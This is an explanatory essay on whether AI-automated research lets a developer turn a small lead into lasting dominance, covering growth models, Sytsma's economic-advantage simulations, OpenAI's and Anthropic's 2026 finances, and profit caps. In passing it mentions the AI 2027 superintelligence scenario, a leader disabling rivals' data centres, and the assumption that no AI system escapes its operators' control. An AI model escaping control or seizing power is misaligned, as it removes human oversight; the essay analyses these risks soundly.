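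How much AI research done by AI could widen a small lead depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing how companies divide their spending between staff and chips as prices change, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each month. This has been true so far, but companies were also buying many more chips during that time.

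Some improvements in algorithms only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model's capability equals its computing power multiplied by either its algorithmic quality or its computing power, whichever is smaller. If a developer has 10 units of computing power and raises its algorithmic quality from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. Raising quality from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer gets more computing power. They mention a more hopeful explanation, that researchers have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models, and would look for other kinds if they had to.

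The other obstacle Eth and Davidson discussed is training time. If a new generation takes three months to train, it cannot speed up research before those three months are over. A developer could use a doubling in training efficiency to halve the time, but it would give up the larger model it could have trained instead. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, avoid this problem.

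*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that govern the feedback, alongside how much AI helps research and how quickly improvements get harder to find. The delay runs from an improvement in capability to the resulting speedup in research, so it also includes the time people take to evaluate and deploy a new system. The delay limits what a small lead is worth. If a full round of this feedback takes three months, a leader three months ahead completes only one round before its rival starts.

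### How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI does not yet do all AI research, so the current feedback is weaker than in Eth and Davidson's scenario. Cunningham and colleagues wrote a condition that also covers partial automation:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The estimate assumes that the first term, r, is 1. The last term is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to accelerate, those seven points would have to more than triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

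The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points means productivity rises about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect has been growing and could soon pass the threshold for doing so.

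Their conclusion is sensitive to r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But 9% is almost certainly too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate behind it very likely exaggerated, and that estimate describes only people's own work, which is just part of research. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is well below either threshold.

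Other measurements also show AI doing more of the work, but it is hard to tell how much faster research is going as a result:

- In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
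- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because an AI can write long programs that a person would have written in a few lines or not at all. OpenAI's figure shows that the company finds AI coding worth paying for, but the share may have started out tiny.

Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, according to the company's own index, while the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are consistent, because if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

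The same thing can happen inside an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step uses half the computing power, cutting one step's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole process. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the steps AI cannot yet improve. Some steps can also improve only up to a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

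They also think that any acceleration is likely to be narrow at first, mostly in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can easily check answers. A developer could then be far ahead in writing code, and perhaps in hacking other people's software, without having a much better product for a hospital or a law firm, so its lead would add more to its power than to its profits.

### What happens to a lead of three months

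*AI 2027* illustrates this feedback with a fictional scenario. OpenBrain, the company with a lead of three to nine months, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By mid-2027, its systems Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of that research, and OpenBrain is making progress ten times as fast as it would without them. It then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

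The scenario's team considered this fast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its members, suggests thinking of it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

Suppose a competitor is three months behind OpenBrain when OpenBrain's research speeds up to ten times the normal rate. Over the next three months, OpenBrain makes 30 months of ordinary progress, while the competitor makes three and reaches the point where OpenBrain sped up. The competitor is then 30 months of ordinary progress behind, but it can speed up too. If both companies continue at the tenfold speed, that gap stays the same, and the competitor is still three calendar months behind.

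Eth and Davidson's formula shows how a lead changes if the speed of progress keeps changing. Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips, one is three months behind the other, and each developer's software doubles in quality in the first month after it automates research. Today's pace is very roughly four doublings a year, so the leader's software starts out twice as good as its rival's. If r is 0.7, it is about five times as good by the time the rival automates its own research. The lead then shrinks, because the leader's progress has slowed while the rival's is at its fastest. Three hundred days after the leader automated its research, its software is slightly less than twice as good as the rival's, so its lead is slightly smaller than it was at the start.

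If r is 3, the leader's doublings become so short that the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days, before the rival has automated its own research. Physical limits would prevent infinite growth, but the leader might reach those limits while its rival was still relying on people. A rival only one month behind would have automated its research by then, but its software would be half as good as the leader's when it did so, and about a tenth as good six weeks later.

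So a small lead widens a great deal only if r is well above 1, and even then the rival is on the same path one month behind. Once the leader's progress slows, the rival can close most of the gap in about a month. The leader has to make its temporary advantage permanent before the rival catches up, for example by disabling the rival's data centres. The conclusion is much the same in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, where a lead stays constant in time while growing in capability.

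Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power. The calculation supports this for the period of fastest progress. It could also understate the danger, because rivals rarely have equal numbers of chips. A leader with twice as many could run more experiments, so its rival would progress more slowly and might fall further behind each month. But software improvements are easier to copy than chips. If the leader's best ideas leak within weeks, its rivals can skip the work of finding them and may catch up even with fewer chips.

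Winning such a race would not necessarily give the company control. *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that if the leader's superintelligence does what its makers want, power will by default go to at most a few dozen technology executives and members of the American government. They would be too divided to rule as dictators. The company's owners might become very powerful, but they would have to share that power with officials who could have stopped them.

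### How a lead could widen without an intelligence explosion

A leader might also pull away just by using AI more widely and earning more from it. Sytsma (2026) modelled this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which capability, deployment and investment reinforce each other so strongly that the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies. The leader and follower in the model are countries or groups of countries, but some of the mechanisms also apply to companies.

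The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware available to run it. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories and machines, matters when investment responds slowly. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income per person. Sytsma measures all the gaps as logarithms, so a technology gap of 0.5 means the leader's technology is about 65% better.

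When there is enough hardware, the model is fairly simple once the leader's initial advantage has ended:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

A negative λx means that the technology gap tends to close as knowledge spreads. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else happened. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which a technology lead produces a larger lead. λz is the corresponding rate for the deployment gap and is always negative here. β measures how much a country's AI improves because people use it, and ρ measures how much use increases because the AI improves.

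The gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

For the leader not to pull away, the gaps must tend to shrink by themselves, and this tendency must be stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to more use and more use leads to better AI. In one of Sytsma's examples, λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04, while β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81. The loop is therefore stronger, and the leader pulls away even though knowledge spreads quickly and AI never speeds up its own development.

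If the leader has too few chips or too little electricity to use AI as widely as it would like, its advantage in deployment can grow only as fast as its advantage in hardware. The important feedback loop then runs from income to hardware, to wider use, to better AI, and back to income. If μ is the share of an income advantage that goes into hardware and λh is how quickly the hardware gap closes, the main condition for stability becomes λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ.

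Sytsma combines spare or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment, which gives four cases:

| | Spare hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead grows if better AI and wider use reinforce each other faster than knowledge spreads | The lead grows if the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Slow investment** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The same loop applies, and delays in investment also affect whether the lead grows |

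Scarce hardware can protect the follower. In another of Sytsma's examples, technology, deployment and hardware gaps all close at a rate of 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With spare hardware, the leader would pull away, because β × ρ (0.08) is greater than 0.15 × 0.15 (about 0.02). With scarce hardware, the comparison is 0.015 against 0.01, and the gap eventually closes. But if μ and β are high enough, scarcity helps the leader, because it can buy enough hardware to end its own shortage and the follower cannot.

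### What the simulations can and cannot tell

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantage faded. About 80% of the simulations met the conditions for the lead to keep growing. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

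The length of the head start had little effect on whether a lead grew, but more on how large it became. With fast investment, the share of simulations that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. With slow investment, it rose from 39% to 58%. This follows from the equations, in which any lead grows if the conditions for stability fail, but a smaller lead takes longer to become large.

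Sytsma's most important finding is that, in the model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In 80 others, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two through the loop between use and quality alone. These 82 simulations took longer than those with an intelligence explosion, which needed about ten years on average.

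These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. They are not probabilities, and he does not present them as forecasts. He drew λx evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so five in eight simulations began with an intelligence explosion. He drew β and ρ between 0 and 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of λx and λz cannot exceed about 0.11 when both are negative. Most of the remaining simulations therefore also failed the condition for spare hardware. A researcher who thought that people's use of AI does little to improve it would choose a lower range for β and find that far more leads closed.

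Whether an intelligence explosion is sufficient also depends on who has one. Sytsma based the highest value of λx on Eth and Davidson's work. If software doubles every six months, its natural logarithm grows by about 1.4 a year. If research then speeds up fourfold for the leader alone, the leader gains an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of this gain matters for the overall quality of AI and that three-quarters of the advantage disappears as knowledge spreads, which leaves about 0.5 a year.

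If the follower automates its research at the same speed, the extra 4.2 drops to zero. Both sides then have an intelligence explosion, but the gap between them no longer drives its own growth, so λx would be closer to its ordinary negative value. We can therefore learn little from the simulations about a race in which the follower is only a few months from automating its own research. They model a follower that stays at the old speed for years, perhaps because it cannot get the chips.

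Several other assumptions make lasting dominance easier to reach. One is that the values stay constant for 20 years, but a real follower might copy more, or work harder to catch up, as it fell further behind. Sytsma notes that this could leave a very large but finite gap instead of one that grows without end. Two others are that no alliances form against the leader and that no AI system escapes its operators' control.

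Sytsma also assumes that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour, so each additional AI worker is as useful as the last, even with no people to work with. If people remain necessary for some tasks, adding more AI brings smaller gains, which weakens the loops as long as people do much of the work. He shows that a decisive economic advantage could still arise, but this would change how quickly it does. In a slow takeoff, AI might transform many industries while it still needs people, which is when a follower has the best chance of catching up.

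### When a follower can still change the outcome

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income per person was five times its own. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to build data centres. In ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. He tested three strengths of each policy on the simulations that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

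Without an intelligence explosion, medium denial prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 68% of cases, and strong denial did so in 93%. Even strong containment succeeded in only 19%. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded in 12% of cases and strong containment in fewer than 1%. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but even then strong denial succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

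Strong denial requires the follower or its allies to control something the leader cannot easily replace. A country that makes essential chips or the machines for producing them might control such a thing, but a company usually does not. An AI developer that falls behind can't impose export controls on its competitor, though it can buy more chips, hire the competitor's staff or ask a government to step in.

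The leading company also has less to reinvest than Sytsma's leading country. Cunningham and colleagues say that better AI already brings individual companies more revenue, which they use to buy more chips and build better AI, but that investors still provide most of the money AI developers spend. If investors expect several companies to do well, they may finance the follower too, so a small lead in revenue will not necessarily become a large lead in hardware. A company can widen its lead by reinvesting only if it keeps enough of the value its systems create, or persuades investors that it eventually will.

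## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and who keeps the rest

Economists think innovators usually keep very little of the value of their innovations. In 2004 William Nordhaus of Yale estimated that American companies had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got nearly all the rest, mainly through lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the analysis to major industries and came to the same conclusion.

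Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. If a company's costs fall and it cuts its price by less, it keeps the difference until competitors catch up. He compared productivity with prices and profits in American business outside farming, and inferred that companies kept only about 7% of each gain at first, and that competition then eroded that share by about 20% a year. He counted only profit above a normal return on investment, so a company could keep almost none of an innovation's value and still earn enough to stay in business.

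### What a four-month monopoly is worth

A simple formula shows how these two causes combine. It is an illustration, not Nordhaus's own calculation. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount every year for ever. The innovator first keeps a share *a* of that value, its share erodes at a rate *k* a year, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later money count for less. Counting all future years, the innovator keeps:

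share of total value = a × r / (r + k)

With a discount rate of 10%, an initial share of 7% and erosion of 20% a year, the innovator keeps 2.3% of the value, close to Nordhaus's estimate. Without erosion, it would keep the full 7%. If it started with all the value and its share eroded at 20% a year, it would keep a third.

An AI developer with close rivals might start with all the value of a new ability but lose it much faster than Nordhaus's ordinary innovator. If its monopoly is total but lasts four months on average (*a* is 100% and *k* is 3), it keeps 3.2% of the total value, not much more than the ordinary innovator does. It would keep 6.3% if the monopoly lasted eight months on average, and about 17% if it lasted two years.

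The formula assumes constant value, but people use a good technology more each year. If the value grows by 5% a year, the developer's share in the four-month case falls from 3.2% to 1.6%, because more of the value arrives after the monopoly has ended. The developer earns slightly more money than it would without growth, but its customers and competitors gain far more from the growth.

A company can keep much more of the value if it is first repeatedly. Suppose a new generation of models appears every four months and doubles the total value of AI. Competition has made the older abilities cheap, so the leader can charge a premium only for what the newest generation adds. That addition is half of the total value, so a company that is first every time keeps half, even though each of its monopolies lasts only four months. If each generation instead added the same fixed amount, the newest of the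 15 generations released over five years would provide less than 7% of the total value, and the company would keep only that share. Repeated short leads are therefore worth most while the value of AI is growing very fast.

### Two sets of accounts

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned Nasdaq listing and added its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI has not published its accounts. Its 2025 figures come from audited statements that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Zitron first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published in Where's Your Ed At. Its 2026 figures come from documents OpenAI gave investors, which the *Wall Street Journal* saw and Jin described in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as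 Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

The table shows figures for the two most recent quarters, in billions of dollars. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its loss and margin. The Anthropic figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

| | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
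|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −10.1 | −10.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| As a share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted figures make both companies look better because they exclude the shares given to staff. For OpenAI, these shares cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and including them would bring its operating loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic also excludes about $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. With all costs included, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

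Anthropic's revenue lead is probably smaller than it looks. Both companies sell through cloud providers, but Anthropic counts the full price of each sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI might report $80 in revenue. The profit would be the same, but Anthropic would have higher revenue and a lower margin. This accounting difference can't explain why one company has a small loss and the other has a loss larger than its revenue.

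Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but this is a poor measure of its business because about $94 billion of it was a non-cash accounting loss. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts the company's operating cash flow over the same nine months at positive $6.6 billion.

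Many reports about these companies use the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion in September. Four times its booked third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, a normal difference for a company growing this fast. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion for the same month. That is harder to reconcile with the accounts, because OpenAI would have taken in $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August together. The sources may have counted contracts that customers had not yet started paying for. Anthropic left its October run rate blank in the amended filing, so Sacra's figure of $80 billion is an outside estimate.

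### What the research costs

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. For each dollar of revenue, it spent about 57 cents on serving customers, 44 cents on sales and marketing, 12 cents on administration and $1.47 on research and development, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 43% in 2025, up from under 30% in 2024. That is respectable for a business with modest research costs, but OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion that year even if it had spent nothing on research.

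A comparable figure for Anthropic can't be calculated from its computing bill, because the bill covers research as well as serving customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, which implies that serving customers cost about 56% of revenue. The margin may have been higher, because all of Anthropic's computing, including research, came to only about 48% of revenue that quarter. Serving customers also has other costs, though, such as the cloud providers' share of sales.

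Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter because the company rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi argues that Anthropic is already profitable for the purposes that matter most. He points out that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its later operating loss doesn't refute him, since most of the loss came from the donations and the short-notice computing. But a 15% adjusted margin in a quarter of enormous demand doesn't prove that the business would stay profitable in a weaker market.

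Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a 2025 conversation with John Collison of the payments company Stripe that these losses look different if each model is treated as a separate company. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and that year it spends $10 billion on a third. The developer's loss grows from $800 million in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025, although each of the first two models earned twice what it cost to train.

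The example's arithmetic is correct, but it makes spending on the next model look optional. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If the company stopped developing new models, most of that revenue could soon go to rivals. Its research spending is therefore closer to a recurring operating cost than to a long-term investment.

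A model that cost $2 billion to develop and brought in $500 million a month more than it cost to serve would need four months to pay for itself, but the median model to top Epoch's index has stayed there for only about seven weeks. The model could still recover its cost, because customers don't all leave when a better one appears. The developer's profit depends on how much customers keep buying after that, and at what price.

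### What happens to prices

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. Eth and Davidson used an estimate that it halves every 3.6 months, which is a 90% fall each year.

The price of the best available model has fallen much less. GPT-4 launched in 2023 at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. More than three years later, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50, according to Sacra. Newer models also write far more tokens on a hard task, so a customer who always wants the best model can spend more per task than in 2023. Competition has cut profits on old abilities much more than on new ones.

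In June 2025, within two months of releasing o3, OpenAI cut the model's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said it had made the same model cheaper to run, but without competition from Google it would have had less reason to pass the whole saving on to customers.

Price cuts continued in 2026. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. It also reports that Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

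Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Without them, and with the same use, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The loss is small for now, and the estimate may overstate it, since some customers would have used Claude less at the old prices. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. A cut that large leaves revenue unchanged only if use rises tenfold.

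A slightly more capable model can justify a much higher price if it saves a person's time. Suppose a programming task requires a model to read two million tokens and write 200,000. At Anthropic's list prices, the task costs $30 with Fable 5.1, $12 with Opus 5.5 and $6 with Sonnet 5.5. If the engineer who checks the result costs $100 an hour, Fable is worth the extra $24 over Sonnet if it saves her 15 minutes. Sonnet is the clear choice for sorting a million customer emails, because both models make few mistakes on that task.

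### Users, cloud companies and chip makers

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. It had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI has started to earn money from the rest through advertising, and said in August that ad revenue was heading for $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each person who doesn't pay.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans to choose between keeping these tools for a month and giving them up for a sum of money. The average user wanted $98 to give them up. For about 82 million regular users over 12 months, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. They estimated that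 the leading companies' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion that year.

On those figures, the companies collected about 7% of the total value as revenue. Nordhaus's innovators also kept about 7% at first, but as profit, whereas OpenAI had an operating loss of $8.8 billion in 2024. The $97 billion estimate is uncertain because people may not know how much they would miss a tool until they lose it. It also leaves out what businesses gained.

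The companies also collect so little because users can easily switch between them. Users in that experiment had to imagine life without any generative AI. If they had to give up only ChatGPT, most could switch to Claude or Gemini and would want far less than $98. A company with close rivals can charge only for the difference between its product and the next best one, however much people value AI as a whole.

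Much of the money developers collect goes to their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That would be more than OpenAI's entire revenue, with investors making up the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and made an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion.

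Cloud companies in turn spend heavily on chips. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia had revenue of about $130 billion, a gross margin of about 75% and a net profit of nearly $73 billion. OpenAI's gross margin in roughly the same year was under 30%. Nvidia had fewer close competitors than any AI developer, and it sold to all the developers, so it didn't need to predict which of them would succeed.

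The large cloud companies can also gain in several ways. Google and Amazon sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models to their own customers and own part of the company. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone. Amazon and Google were also among the major backers that had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, as Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, so the accounting charge behind its huge net loss is partly a gain for them.

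These gains depend on developers being able to pay. If AI turns out less profitable than investors expect, a company that is a developer's supplier, reseller and shareholder could lose in all three roles. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of this kind, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

### A commodity, or three or four firms with good margins

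Some investors think AI models are becoming a commodity, so similar that customers choose between them on price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Sacra observes that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

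Customers can switch developers for other reasons too. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced a competing product, Claude for Legal. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of its customers aren't bound by long contracts.

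Amodei, however, expects AI to resemble cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large firms with profits that are neither zero nor astronomical. He made the comparison in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought AI models differ more than cloud services do, because each is good at different things. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in investors believing this.

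Textbook economics supports part of his argument. If a few firms sell identical products, choose how much capacity to build and then let the market set the price, the share of the price that exceeds the cost of serving one more customer is:

margin = 1 / (number of firms × price sensitivity)

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is 1.5, three equal firms each get a margin of 22%, and ten each get 7%. So firms with identical products can have a decent margin if there are few of them. But they have to pay for research out of that margin. At 22%, a company would need revenue of about $86 billion to cover OpenAI's 2025 research costs. Most companies could not raise the money to try, which is why there might be only three or four firms.

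Research on customer behavior also gives Amodei some support. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. New models found most of their users within weeks. Some took customers from competing models, while others mainly attracted new use, which would be unlikely if customers saw them all as the same product. Many applications used several models at once, which makes it easy to leave a supplier but also suggests that the models are good at different things.

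Vercel's figures show the same thing in spending. Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money while open-weight models handled more than half of the text. Anthropic therefore handled less than half of the text, so its customers must have paid, at a minimum, nearly twice as much per unit as customers of all the other models on average. They could have switched to a cheaper model on the same platform at any time.

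The commodity reading fits abilities that several companies have offered for six months or more, while Amodei's better fits the newest abilities. That division could last for years if companies keep finding improvements that customers will pay for. If models become good enough for most work, more customers will choose cheaper models, and the companies with the largest research budgets will suffer most.

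Current margins are also a poor test of either reading, because computing power is scarce. Anthropic said in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company that is selling all it can has little to gain by undercutting a rival. Once it has idle chips, it earns something from any customer who pays more than the cost of electricity, so it has much more reason to cut prices. Anthropic expects to spend about $447.5 billion on computing commitments before 2031, and its competitors are expanding too.

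### Why revenue grows while leads stay short

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. It overtook OpenAI in sales even though OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index for most of the previous two and a half years. Jin and PYMNTS both point to business customers, and PYMNTS points to Claude's coding tool in particular. A lead in something many companies urgently want appears to have been worth more than a narrow lead in average performance.

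Most of the growth came from customers using AI far more. The number who spent at least $100,000 a year on Claude rose from about 950 to 11,900. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who cut back or left. This doesn't necessarily show loyalty to Anthropic, because the same customers may have increased their spending on OpenAI's models just as much.

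When total demand grows this fast, a company can lose its lead and still sell more than ever. Zvi thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when customers were less impressed by its models than by OpenAI's. Its revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. But customers had more work for AI than either company could handle. OpenAI grew at about the same rate as Anthropic, and Anthropic added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue while OpenAI added $3.3 billion.

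If the market stopped growing, each company could gain customers only by taking them from another, and a seven-week lead would be worth much less, but each company's bills would not fall to match. In the 12 months from October 2026, Anthropic is due to pay about $70 billion in computing commitments, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

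## OpenAI's profit cap and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue in 2025, but in 2019 its leaders were preparing for profits too large for any group of investors to keep. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of such profits. Both plans matter most if one developer can get far ahead of its rivals and keep a large share of what its systems are worth.

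### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit, and limited what investors and employees could earn from it. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company.

Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. If an investor put in $10 million and her share of the profits came to $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $4 billion. If her share came to $600 million, she would keep all of it.

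That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a company that built AGI might capture "the light cone of all future value", and that one group of investors should not have that. A light cone is the part of space and time that anything happening here could ever affect, so he meant everything of value that people could ever reach.

OpenAI's profit cap was much lower than the Windfall Clause's threshold. It limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment. That round raised over $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), so their total returns were capped at over $10 billion, or about 0.01% of world output in 2019. These investors could therefore reach their limit while OpenAI was still an ordinary large company.

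Later investors negotiated their own caps. An online post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a sixfold cap would become 37-fold in ten years.

### A promise to share a windfall

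*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a binding promise that any AI developer could sign. The developer would donate a rising share of its profits if they ever passed set fractions of world output. OpenAI helped fund the report, whose lead author gave an OpenAI email address. A shorter 2019 version with the same title defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI.

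The 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues includes a schedule that works like income tax brackets, as an illustration and not a firm proposal. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, a round figure for 2026.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share owed of profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
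| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

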